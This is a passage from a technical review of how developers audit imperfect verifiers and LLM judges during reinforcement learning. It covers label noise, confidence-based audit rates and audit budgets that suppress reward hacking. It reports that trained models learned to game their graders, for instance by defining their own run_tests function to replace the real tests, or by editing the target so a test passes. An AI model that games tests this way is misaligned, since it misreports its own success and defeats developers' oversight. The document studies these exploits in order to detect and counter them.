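The guarantee also assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. With such a verifier, total correctness could fall even as accepted errors fell, because the policy might stop writing correct responses that the verifier rejects.

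The same verifier caught 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator but only 17% from a stronger one. Labels collected early in training may therefore overstate how well the verifier works later on, although *Checking the Checkers* notes that nobody has measured this effect directly during reinforcement learning.

Developers can also use audits to estimate a verifier's error rates and adjust the rewards for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, auditing both accepted and rejected responses. Correcting for both error rates raised scores on six benchmarks by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points compared with the same set-up without the correction. This approach depends on how the errors are modelled. If the correction applies one error rate to all accepted responses, it still rewards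 a trick that always passes as much as a correct answer.

### When the trusted label is noisy

So far the trusted label has been exact. Suppose instead that it equals true quality plus an independent error η with variance τ². A developer who subtracts the label from a grader's score gets e − η instead of the grader's real error e. Every grader's measured error on that response contains the same −η, so noise in the label looks exactly like an error that all the graders share. It adds τ² to the measured variance of their average error and leaves their disagreement unchanged.

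For example, suppose five graders each have error variance 1, with ρ = 0.4. Their average error has variance 0.52, so the panel is worth 1.9 independent graders. If the labels have noise with variance 0.5, the average error appears to have variance 1.02 and the correlation appears to be 0.6, so the developer would conclude that the panel is worth only 1.5.

The bias can also go the other way. If the label source and the graders all overrate long responses, subtracting the label cancels the shared error, so the estimate misses it. This can affect any estimate that uses another reward model as the truth, including the effective number of about 1.5 that Afrin and Shihab measured for their panel of four.

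They show that a second source of labels removes the noise, provided that its errors are independent of the first source's and of the graders'. The developer measures the average error once against each source and multiplies the two results:

(e − η₁)(e − η₂) = e² − eη₁ − eη₂ + η₁η₂.

The last three terms average zero, which leaves the variance of the real error. Afrin and Shihab checked this with 200,000 simulated errors whose true variance was 0.625.

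| Variance of label noise | Estimate from one source | Estimate from two sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.50 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1.00 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

Independent sources are hard to find in practice. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible label sources. The models' rankings of responses had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no verifier could determine which was right. Unit tests for a set of programming tasks didn't help either, because the small model generating the programs never wrote one that passed. The two-source method has therefore worked only in simulation, where the errors were independent by construction.

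Trusted labels can also be systematically wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from a weak test suite but seemed wrong under additional tests. The researchers wrote rules to separate real mistakes from defects in the additional tests, such as invalid inputs or mismatched conventions. As they revised the rules, the share of programs confirmed as wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%. Treating the additional tests as ground truth would therefore have mislabelled many acceptable programs. Agreement between training runs could not settle whether the tests were at fault either, because models trained with five different seeds could all adopt the same wrong convention.

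Random and systematic label errors affect projected audit correction differently. Suppose that audits miss a fraction m of accepted errors and mark a fraction f of correct responses as wrong, at random within each group. Because the projection makes the directions for the two groups exact opposites, the formulas of Moya and colleagues imply that the expected correction keeps its direction and is multiplied by 1 − m − f. If both rates are 10%, it keeps 80% of its strength. Without the projection, the correct responses marked as wrong would also push the policy away from correct answers in general. But if the audits always mark the same type of correct response as wrong, such as programs that follow an unusual convention, the policy will learn to avoid that type with or without the projection.

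### How many labels a guarantee needs

The guarantee that Afrin and Shihab derived for scores in a fixed range, here from 0 to 1, also uses two label sources. This certificate is an upper limit on the winner's error that holds with a stated probability, and it requires labels on the same scale for two responses to each of m prompts. Subtracting one response's measured error from the other's removes the offset b. Doing this with each label source, multiplying the two differences, averaging over prompts and halving the result gives an estimate of the error variance v. The certificate then adds an allowance for sampling error,

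4√(log(1/δ)/2m),

where δ, the accepted risk that the variance is still too low, was 0.025.

Afrin and Shihab's test used an exact check of the answer as one label source and a reward model as the other. With only 80 pairs, this allowance was much larger than the estimated variance of 0.017, so the certificate was valid but uninformative. The allowance would still be 0.17 with 1,000 pairs and 0.05 with 10,000. It would shrink to the size of the estimated variance only at about 100,000 pairs, the number they calculated.

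Even that many pairs would not make the certificate useful for a search over 32 candidates. Apart from the offset, its limit on the winner's error is

√(2v log(K/δ)) + (2/3)log(K/δ).

For K = 32 and δ = 0.025, the part of the limit that doesn't depend on v is already 4.8, although the error cannot exceed 2. Afrin and Shihab also give a tighter version, but its limit would still be about 2.9 even if v were known to be exactly 0.017. More labels improve the variance estimate but don't remove the penalty for allowing rare, large errors. A useful certificate would need more labels and either a narrower range of possible errors or a justified assumption about their tails.

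## Setting audit rates by the grader's confidence

Moya and colleagues audited every accepted response at the same rate. Most graders can supply a confidence with each grade, so a developer can audit low-confidence grades more often. This gives a more precise estimate of the grader's error rate from the same number of trusted labels, but the confidence must keep predicting the grader's errors while the policy trains.

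### The procedure

A confidence-scaled audit has five steps:

1. Get a confidence for each grade. A judge can state one, or the developer can use the probability the model gave to its verdict, the agreement among repeated gradings of the same output, or the spread of an ensemble's scores.
2. Calibrate it. The developer collects trusted labels for a random sample of outputs, groups the grades by confidence and counts the mistakes in each group. If grades given at 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, the developer treats them as 80%.
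3. Convert each group's error rate into an audit probability α, between a floor such as 1% and a maximum of 1.
4. Audit each output with its own probability, and record that probability.
5. Divide each audit's correction by α when calculating the estimate.

The last step is inverse-propensity weighting, which projected audit correction also uses. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, estimate the average trusted label over many outputs by averaging

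f + (a/α)(Y − f).

Here f is the label predicted from the grade, Y is the trusted label, and a is 1 if the output is audited and 0 otherwise. Since a averages α, the output's chance of an audit, the correction averages Y − f, so the estimate is right on average however poor the predictions are. The developer must set α above zero for every output before anyone sees the label.

### Why the rate should follow the spread of the error

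Poor predictions don't bias the estimate, but they do make it noisier. For n outputs, its variance is

(1/n)(Var(Y) + E[(Y − f)²(1/α − 1)]).

Let s² be the expected squared error of the prediction for a given kind of output. If the predictions are calibrated, their errors average zero, so s is the standard deviation of the error. The audit rates affect the variance only through E[s²/α]. If audits all cost the same and the budget allows an average rate of B, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

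(E[s])² = (E[(s/√α)·√α])² ≤ E[s²/α] × B.

So E[s²/α] can't fall below (E[s])²/B. It reaches that minimum when s/√α is proportional to √α, which means that α is proportional to s:

α = B·s/E[s].

Slightly raising the audit rate α for one kind of output reduces the variance in proportion to s²/α². If this ratio is higher for some kinds of output than for others, moving audits to those kinds improves the estimate. The best rates therefore make the ratio equal for all kinds. If the formula gives a rate above 1, the developer audits every output of that kind and divides the remaining budget among the others. If auditing one kind of output costs c times as much as auditing the others, its rate should be lower by a factor of √c.

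Uniform audits with the same predictions would give E[s²]/B, so varying the rates saves a fraction Var(s)/E[s²] of the labels. If the confidence carries no information, every output has the same s and varying the rates saves nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose a grader is confident about 80% of its grades, of which 2% are wrong, and unsure about the other 20%, of which 30% are wrong. To estimate the overall share of wrong grades, the developer sets Y to 1 for a wrong grade and 0 for a right one, so f is 0.02 for confident grades and 0.30 for unsure ones. The standard deviation of the error is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14 for confident grades and √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.46 for unsure ones, so the developer should audit unsure grades about 3.3 times as often. The table shows how this works with 50,000 outputs and 1,000 audits.

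| Grades | Outputs | Audit rate | Audits | Outputs each audit stands for | Mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 40,000 | 1.4% | 550 | 73 | 11 |
| Unsure | 10,000 | 4.5% | 450 | 22 | 135 |

The audits find mistakes in 146 of the outputs checked, or 14.6%. This is almost twice the true error rate of 7.6%, because outputs the grader was unsure about are audited more often. Weighting each mistake by the number of outputs it represents corrects the estimate. The 11 confident mistakes represent about 800 outputs and the 135 unsure ones about 3,000, which gives 3,800 mistakes in 50,000 outputs.

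A developer who audited at a uniform rate and ignored the grader's confidence would need nearly 1,700 audits for the same precision, so the method needs about 41% fewer. Part of that reduction comes from using the predicted error rates in the estimate, which alone would lower the number of uniform audits needed to about 1,390.

Making the audit rate proportional to the chance of a mistake would give an estimate no more precise than one from uniform audits that ignored the grader's confidence. Unsure grades would be audited 15 times as often as confident ones, leaving only about 210 audits for the confident grades, each representing 190 outputs.

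Zrnic and Candès tested the method on surveys and scientific data, with predictions from ordinary machine-learning models. On a Pew Research Center survey about the 2020 US presidential election, varying the sampling rate needed about 25% fewer labels than uniform sampling with the same predictions. It needed over 60% fewer on census data about age and income, and 20–25% fewer on protein structures. Compared with uniform sampling that used no predictions, it needed between 70% and somewhat over 85% fewer labels. None of these tests used a language model to grade outputs, and nothing was optimised against the predictions.

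### How well confidence predicts mistakes

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured how well judges' confidence reflected their accuracy in choosing the better of two responses. The table shows two measures on AlpacaEval, a set of requests to chat assistants. "Gap" is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence. "Ranking" is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

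| Source of confidence | GPT-4 Turbo, gap | GPT-4 Turbo, ranking | Mistral 7B, gap | Mistral 7B, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.374 | 0.457 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.414 | 0.490 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.075 | 0.632 |

The judges were overconfident, which calibration can correct. But calibration only changes the number attached to each confidence level, so it can't help if a judge's confidence is as high for wrong verdicts as for right ones. For choosing which verdicts to audit, Mistral 7B's own confidence was useless, and GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence was only slightly better than chance.

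The third method, simulated annotators, prompts the judge five times, each time with five examples of a different person's preferences, and averages the resulting probabilities. If the verdict changes with the examples, the confidence is low. For GPT-4 Turbo, examples with random labels instead of real preferences produced most of the improvement, reducing the gap to 0.113 and raising the ranking score to 0.705. Generating 20 chains of reasoning and measuring how much they differed worked less well on Mistral 7B, with ranking scores of 0.572 or lower.

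The best-known result for ensembles of reward models is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which choosing new labels by disagreement worked no better than choosing at random. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) had a model with 417 million parameters choose 4,096 comparisons of Reddit summaries to learn from. At each step, it requested the human label for one of 16 random comparisons. Choosing the comparison with the least certain prediction, or the one containing the summary that a randomly chosen ensemble member scored highest, also did not work significantly better than choosing at random.

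The researchers then replaced the human labels with predictions from a model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the true probability of each label. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Earlier researchers working on simulated robots and Atari games had found that they could use disagreement to choose useful comparisons in about three quarters of tasks, but their reward models did not all start from one pretrained language model.

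Gleave and Irving wanted labels that would improve the reward model, not labels for estimating how often it is wrong. When people disagree about which of two summaries is better, the model's prediction is uncertain, but one more label would improve the model little. Such comparisons still deserve more audits when the aim is to estimate the error rate, because their labels vary so much. The ensemble's disagreement was a poor guide to error, but its combined probabilities were well calibrated. The experiment is therefore evidence against using disagreement to set audit rates, but not against using calibrated probabilities. It covered only summarisation, where the researchers note that random choice may be unusually hard to beat.

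*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) suggests that choosing carefully what to check helps little if the model of the grader is wrong. It tested rules for choosing which pairs a judge should compare to find the best few items in a list. With 120 comparisons and no correction for the judge's bias, a better rule raised the share of top items found only from 0.50 to 0.51. Combining the rule with a model of the bias helped more than the sum of their separate gains. However, these comparisons were extra verdicts from the judge, not trusted labels.

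### When training produces confident mistakes

The developer measures a grader's calibration on one set of outputs, and it may not hold for the outputs that the policy produces after more training. In the worked example, 2% of confident grades were wrong. If some of those mistakes come from an exploit, training can make the exploit more common, and fewer than four doublings of the odds of a confident mistake would raise the error rate from 2% to 20%. Training can also raise the confidence itself. If the proxy score is the probability that a judge gives to a favourable verdict, a policy that learns to raise the score makes the judge more confident, whether or not the verdict is right.

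Suppose training pushes the error rate among confident grades to 20%, while the rate among unsure grades stays at 30%. The true error rate is now 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 22%. A developer who audits only unsure grades finds mistakes in 6% of all outputs, the same as before training, and has no sign that anything has changed.

With the rates in the table, the developer would find about 110 mistakes among the 550 confident grades instead of 11, and the weighted estimate would average 22%. But these rates are no longer efficient, because the standard deviation for confident grades has risen to 0.40. The efficient audit rate for unsure grades is now only about 1.15 times the rate for confident ones. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 1,000 uniform audits.

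The developer therefore has to recalibrate on the current policy's outputs. Zrnic and Candès saw a similar problem with a prediction model trained on only 10 examples. If they left the model unchanged, varying the sampling rates could do worse than uniform sampling. Retraining it after every 100 new labels reduced the number of labels needed by 30–35% compared with uniform sampling. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) instead treats the choice of rates as a robust optimisation problem, which gives some protection if the uncertainty estimates are poor.

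### The audit floor

Recalibration can find confident mistakes only if some confident grades get audits, and the floor guarantees this. Suppose an exploit appears in 5% of outputs, the grader is always confident about it, and the floor is 1%. Each output then has a 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 chance of containing the exploit and getting an audit. The probability that the exploit escapes 6,000 outputs is

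(1 − 0.0005)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

At 16 responses per prompt, 6,000 outputs cover only 375 prompts. A minimum audit rate of 1% requires about 60 audits. Without a minimum, audits would never catch the exploit.

Audits have a 95% chance of catching an exploit when the number of outputs, multiplied by the exploit's share of them and by the minimum audit rate, is about 3. If the exploit appears in one output in a thousand, reaching that chance takes about 300,000 outputs at a minimum rate of 1%, or 60,000 at 5%. These figures assume that the auditor recognises the exploit on seeing it.

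A floor also limits the noise in the estimate. At 1%, no audit can stand for more than 100 outputs, whereas an audit made at a rate of 0.01% would stand for 10,000, and a single mistake could dominate the result. Zrnic and Candès avoid such weights by mixing the confidence-based rate with the uniform rate B:

(1 − τ)α + τB.

In their sequential experiments, which updated the prediction model as labels arrived, they set τ to 0.5. In the worked example, where B is 2%, the same τ sets a minimum audit rate of 1% and changes the rates to 1.7% for confident grades and 3.3% for unsure ones. If the original calibration is still right, the mixture needs only about 7% more audits for the same precision.

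The floor matters most when the confidence comes from agreement among graders. Without it, the developer would never audit unanimous grades and would miss unanimous errors like those Kohli found.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A simpler rule trusts every grade above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a stronger judge or a person. Jung and colleagues choose the threshold in a way that guarantees a minimum rate of agreement with people. The developer picks a target, such as 90% agreement, and an accepted risk δ that the guarantee fails, such as 10%. The procedure then uses a calibration set with human labels:

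1. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999.
2. Count the grades that meet it and the number of those that disagree with the human label.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. This is the highest rate at which the probability of so few disagreements would still be at least δ.
4. If the limit is no more than 10%, lower the threshold slightly and repeat.
5. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

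For example, if 200 grades meet the threshold and 10 of them disagree with people, the observed rate is 5% and the upper limit is about 7.6%, so the threshold passes. With no disagreements, 22 grades are enough, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure avoids the need to correct for multiple tests.

Jung and colleagues used the method to link three judges. Mistral 7B graded first, GPT-3.5 received the cases on which Mistral was not confident enough, and GPT-4 Turbo received what remained. Each judge had its own confidence threshold, calibrated on the cases that earlier judges had left ungraded. On Reddit summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the three judges graded 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Trusting GPT-4 Turbo whenever its confidence was at least 90% covered 89.6% of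 cases but met the target in only 42.0% of splits.

The remaining 44.3% of cases still need grades from another source, and they were probably harder for people too. In a similar test on chat responses, human annotators agreed 81.5% of the time on the cases that the judges declined and 90.2% of the time on those they graded. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that declining cases can bias an evaluation if the decision to decline is related to the evaluated model's performance. A score based only on confidently graded outputs may therefore be too high for a model that does worst on the others.

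The guarantee assumes that the calibration set and the graded outputs come from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues tested it with different distributions by calibrating on responses from one group of chat models and grading responses from another. Agreement still reached each target in more than 90% of runs, although at a 90% target the judges graded only 31.8% of cases. The test did not include a policy trained against the judges, and such training could shift the distribution towards responses they overrate.

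The guarantee is also an average over all trusted grades. A 90% guarantee can hold even if an exploit fools the judges every time, as long as it appears in no more than a tenth of the outputs they grade. Training may then make the exploit more common. The threshold rule audits every grade below the threshold and none above it, so it produces no labels that could reveal this increase. Randomly auditing a small share of the trusted grades would fix this.

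### How many labels a grader can save

Confidence and weighting reduce the number of trusted labels needed, but the size of the reduction depends on the grader's accuracy. Dorner and colleagues studied a judge evaluating a model that is more capable than the judge. In the extreme case, the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and 5 others right, while model B gets those 80 and 10 others right. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, A scores 95 and B scores 90, because each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as a mistake.

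Trusted labels can remove this bias. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many of these labels the judge's verdicts can replace. They assume that each output is either right or wrong, that the judge marks it as one or the other, and that the developer chooses the labelled outputs uniformly at random. If the correlation between verdict and truth is r, the judge can reduce the number of trusted labels needed for any unbiased estimate by at most a fraction r², however many outputs it grades.

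They also show that r² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model answers correctly. Such a judge can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by at most half. For example, if the model is right 90% of the time, a rule that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, and a judge that meets the condition is no more accurate than that rule.

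High accuracy is weak evidence that a judge will save many labels. Suppose the model and the judge are both right 90% of the time. At best, the judge rejects all of the model's wrong answers, which make up 10% of the total, and an equal number of right ones. Then r² is 0.44, and the judge saves at most 44% of the labels. If it instead accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 45% of wrong ones, it is still right 90% of the time, but r² is only 0.18.

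The researchers estimated the possible savings on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, which compares chat responses. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the saving slightly, but it was still less than half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

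A judge can save more labels if grading is easier than the task. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the most it can save rises from half of the labels to three quarters. The limit of a half matters more as training succeeds, because it applies once the policy becomes more accurate than its grader. The proof covers only uniform audits, so varying the audit rate could save more. Dorner and colleagues also tried sampling separately from groups of similar outputs. For frontier models, the judge still rarely saved more than half of the labels that this sampling needed without it.

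## Spending an audit budget during reinforcement learning

During training, developers can use audits to change rewards as well as to measure a grader's errors. A developer with a limited number of trusted labels has to decide which responses to audit and what reward to give when an audit catches an exploit, a wrong response that passes the verifier by a trick. The audit rates that estimate the error rate most precisely may not be the ones that best discourage gaming.

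### The break-even audit rate

Let a be the reward for passing the verifier, b the reward for an honest failure and c the reward for a caught exploit. If each exploit has a probability α of an audit, and audits always recognise it, its average reward is (1 − α)a + αc. This is less than an honest failure earns when

α > (a − b)/(a − c).

With rewards of 3.5 for a pass, 0.5 for a fail and −2.5 for a caught exploit, the break-even audit rate is one half. Lowering the reward for a caught exploit to −11.5 reduces that rate to one fifth. If a caught exploit only gets the fail reward, the break-even rate is 1, because an exploit then earns the same as a fail when an audit catches it and 3 points more when it escapes.

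Exploits are less attractive when an honest attempt might succeed. If the policy solves a problem honestly with probability s, an honest attempt earns b + s(a − b) on average, and the break-even rate falls to (1 − s)(a − b)/(a − c). With a 40% chance of success and the first set of rewards, the break-even rate is 0.3. Audits therefore matter most on problems the policy cannot solve honestly.

These rates are calculated from the rewards of single responses, but GRPO's advantages also depend on the group's mean and standard deviation, which changes the result. Suppose a group of 16 contains one exploit and 15 failures. If the exploit escapes, its advantage is 3.75. (The earlier figure of 3.9 comes from a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) If an audit catches it and the penalty takes its reward below the fail reward, its advantage is −3.75 however large the penalty is, because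 the standard deviation grows in proportion to the exploit's distance from the mean. The average advantage is therefore (1 − 2α) × 3.75, which stays positive until α reaches one half, even with the penalty of −11.5. If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, the single-reward rule would hold exactly for this group.

The advantage of an exploit that escapes detection also depends on how many other responses in its group pass. In a group of 16, the advantage is 3.75 if the exploit is the only pass and 0.56 if it is one of 12. If all 16 responses pass, every advantage is zero and training doesn't reinforce the exploit.

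### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, a preprint, used this pattern to decide where to spend audits. A weak verifier checks every response in their method, and a strong one can check only a fraction p of the responses that pass. At each training step, the method works as follows:

1. Sort the groups that contain at least one pass by their number of passes, fewest first, and break ties at random.
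2. Audit every pass in the first group, then every pass in the next, for as long as whole groups fit in the budget.
3. Audit the first group that doesn't fit with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by its number of passes.
4. Give each caught exploit a reward of 2b − a, which is as far below the fail reward as the pass reward is above it.

The penalty in the last step can reverse the effect of exploits on training. Suppose that all the passes in a group are exploits, that every other response gets the fail reward b, and that the developer audits the whole group. Each exploit's reward changes from a to 2b − a, while the failures keep b. Every reward r therefore becomes 2b − r, since 2b − b = b. The mean changes in the same way and the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. Training then pushes the policy away from the exploits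 as hard as it would have pushed towards them without the audit. If caught exploits got only the fail reward, all the rewards in the group would be equal and the group would have no effect on training.

In a group of K responses with k passes, where the others all get the fail reward, each pass has an advantage of

√((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk)).

The table applies this to three groups of 16 in which every pass is an exploit. The last column gives the reduction in the exploits' total advantage per label spent on the group.

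| Exploits in the group | Advantage of each | Total advantage | Reduction per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.56 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 6.7 | 1.1 |

The three groups contain 18 passes, so a budget of one third allows six labels. Spending them on the two smaller sets of exploits changes the total advantage from 18.5 to −5.1. Auditing each group with a probability of one third uses the same number of labels on average, but only reduces the total to 6.2, so training still favours the exploits. Random auditing would need a rate above one half, the same break-even rate as before, to make the total negative. A smaller budget is enough when groups are chosen by their number of passes.

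Real groups also contain correct answers, and labelling a correct answer changes nothing. Li and colleagues therefore define the value of a label as the expected reduction in the exploits' total advantage from auditing a group, divided by the number of passes in the group. If this value never rises with the number of passes, their order is the best among methods that audit whole groups, choose groups only by their number of passes and use one fixed penalty. The proof treats the budget as a knapsack, which holds the most value when the items with the highest value per unit of weight go in first. The condition could fail if exploits were much more common in groups with many passes. Li and colleagues checked the condition on responses from saved checkpoints, using two measures of the benefit. Their order was the best possible in 123 of 144 cases and extremely close to it in the others.

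### Results in the LeetCode environment

The rewards of 3.5 and 0.5 come from a programming environment that *Steering RL Training* (2025) introduced. It uses problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and grades each solution by calling a function named run_tests. A response can define its own run_tests, which replaces the real tests. The prompt mentions the function but not this loophole. Before training, Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, gamed the tests or tried to in only 0.09% of responses. It discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and the trained model exploited it in about 79% of responses to evaluation problems. Some of its replacement tests checked nothing, and others contained wrong answers that matched its own solution.

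Li and colleagues began auditing when 24.2% of the model's responses were already exploits, then trained it for another 40 steps. The strong verifier ran the real tests. The budget was 33% of the passes, except in the runs that audited every pass or none. The table shows the range across three random seeds for the last ten steps, apart from the row without audits, which comes from one run. The last column also counts responses that replaced the tests and either solved the problem anyway or still failed.

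| Audits | Caught exploit gets | Exploits | Responses that replaced the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% | 98.3% |
| Single passes at random | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% | 90.9–93.0% |
| Whole groups at random | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% | 83.7–94.5% |
| Groups with fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0.0–0.2% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Every pass | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1% | 1.8–43.0% |
| Every pass | −2.5 | 0.0% | 0.0–0.1% |

Starting audits with the groups that had the fewest passes nearly eliminated exploits within about ten steps. This used between 1,314 and 1,385 labels per run, about half as many as auditing groups in random order. One reason is that 55–63% of the labels in the first five steps revealed an exploit, compared with 44–46% for random order. Another is that the budget was a share of the passes, so the number of labels fell as the exploits disappeared.

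The difference carried over to new problems. Policies trained with random group audits exploited the loophole in 49–62% of responses to test problems, while those trained with targeted audits did so in at most 0.3%. Their rates of correct answers did not differ detectably, so in this environment the targeted audits stopped the gaming without improving the policies' programming.

Counting only exploits can hide how far a trick has spread. On another set of held-out problems, policies trained with random group audits produced exploits in 1.9% of responses to the easiest third and 31.8% of responses to the hardest third. But they replaced the tests in 98.6% of responses to the easiest third. Their solutions to those problems were usually correct, so replacing the tests usually didn't change the outcome. A developer who counted exploits only on easy problems would have missed that the policies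 were replacing the tests almost every time.

The size of the reward for a caught exploit mattered as much as the choice of groups. When a caught exploit got only the fail reward, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left exploits at 46.4%, no better than auditing eight random groups. With the mirrored penalty, the same targeting left them at 0.04%. Each of these results comes from one run. As the table shows, the fail reward did not reliably remove exploits even when the developer audited every pass. Correct responses that also replaced the tests still earned the full reward, which reinforced replacing them.

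Once the penalty was below the fail reward, its exact size seemed to matter less, as expected from the division by the standard deviation. A penalty of −0.25 also suppressed exploits in the one run that tried it, even though the break-even rule for single rewards would have required an audit rate of 80% and the budget was 33%.

Auditing 20% of the passes was enough in both seeds, but auditing 10% left exploits at 40.2% and 45.0%. Raising the penalty to −11.5 at the 10% budget helped only temporarily. Exploits fell to 2.0% by about steps 16 to 20, rose to 10.2% in the last five steps and reached 44.9% within ten steps of further training. In one run at the 10% budget, multiplying the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1 after the division by the standard deviation left exploits at 0.04%.

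### Countdown-Code and the cost of noisy corrections

Targeting particular groups makes the average update differ from that of a full audit. A developer can avoid this bias by auditing at random and using inverse-propensity weighting. Li and colleagues tested this in Countdown-Code, an environment by Khalifa and colleagues. The model gets several numbers and a target. It writes one file with an arithmetic expression and the target, and another with a test. The usual exploit changes the target in the first file to match the expression's value, so the test passes. The strong verifier checks the expression against the original numbers and target.

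A pass earns 1.2 here and a well-formed failure 0.2, so the mirrored penalty is −0.8. The budget covered audits of 28% of passes. With inverse-propensity weighting, a caught exploit gets 1.2 − 2.0/0.28 = −5.94. Since audits catch 28% of exploits, the average reward for an exploit is −0.8, the same as under a full audit. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update also matches that of a full audit.

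The division breaks this match. Suppose a group contains four exploits and four failures, and an audit catches one exploit. Its reward of −5.94 gives it an advantage of −2.42 but also lowers the group's mean, so the three exploits that escaped get +0.59 each and the failures only +0.17. Training still favours the escaped exploits over honest failures. In one run, weighting with the division left exploits at 19.1% in the last ten steps, compared with 0.8% without it.

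Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman avoid this problem by correcting the advantages instead of the rewards. In their method, which Li and colleagues describe and test, the developer audits a whole group with probability q and gives each response the advantage

A + (Z/q)(A′ − A).

Here A is the advantage from the weak verifier, A′ is the advantage after a full audit, and Z is 1 if the developer audits the group and 0 otherwise. The average is A′ for every response, with or without the division by the standard deviation.

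The table gives results from one seed. Correctness and exploits are shares of training responses in the last ten steps. All the weighted corrections used the penalty of −0.8 as their target.

| Audits | Exploits | Correct | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups at random | 50.1% | 40.4% | 2,368 |
| Groups with fewest passes first | 0.1% | 43.2% | 1,403 |
| Single passes, inverse-propensity weighting | 0.8% | 38.7% | 1,341 |
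| Advantage correction, equal rates | 2.2% | 39.8% | 1,429 |
| Advantage correction, higher rates for groups with few passes | 0.3% | 44.7% | 1,498 |
| Every pass | 0.1% | 48.1% | 5,089 |

Both unbiased methods suppressed most of the gaming, but their policies solved fewer problems than those trained by auditing the groups with the fewest passes. On 1,000 test problems, across three seeds, the accuracy gap was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points for inverse-propensity weighting and 8.0 to 11.5 points for the advantage correction at equal rates. Some of the less accurate policies wrote longer answers that hit the length limit, but this explains little of the gap, because almost none of those answers were correct even when the model could finish them.

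A policy trained with a full audit was within about two points of the targeted method in all three seeds. The unbiased methods have the same average update as the full audit, so that average does not explain their worse results. The likely cause is noise. In the group with four exploits and four failures, a full audit gives each exploit an advantage of −0.94. The advantage correction gives each exploit −5.75 if the developer audits the group and +0.94 otherwise. The expected value is still −0.94, but at every step some groups push the policy much too hard and the rest push it the wrong way. Li and colleagues have not identified which part of this randomness harms training.

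Auditing more often in groups with few passes recovered most of the lost accuracy in the one seed tested, with final accuracy 1.2 points below the targeted method's. However, the researchers chose those audit rates using strong verdicts on 5,250 other passes, more than three times as many labels as the run itself used. In LeetCode, the correction at equal audit rates was about as accurate as the targeted method, but this is a weak test because accuracy there barely changed even when gaming was widespread.

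With the same seed, an adapted version of projected audit correction left exploits at 64.8% because it kept rewarding every pass. The original's guarantees do not cover this version. A rule that knew every strong verdict in advance, also tested with this seed, matched the targeted method on gaming and correctness with only 648 labels. No developer could use such a rule, but its result shows that choosing groups by their number of passes still wastes many labels.

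### Auditing to estimate and auditing to train

According to Li and colleagues, Sakib and colleagues recommend the opposite order, auditing groups with more passes first. In their October 2026 blog post on coding agents, which write changes to software, they studied how closely a limited number of audits can reproduce the training signal from the full test suite. They worked from fixed records of agents' attempts and did not train a model, so they measured how noisy the estimate was but not what a policy would learn from it.

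An estimate of the full signal has to be right about every response. In a group with 12 passes, the full tests may overturn many verdicts, and each change also alters the advantages of the correct answers. Leaving the audit of such a group to chance can make the estimate very noisy, which is probably why Sakib and colleagues favour auditing it. Li and colleagues accept a poor estimate for that group because the exploits in it gain little. Their method is designed to make the total push on exploits negative using as little of the audit budget as possible, so it may leave some exploits with an undeserved reward as long as the penalties elsewhere outweigh them.

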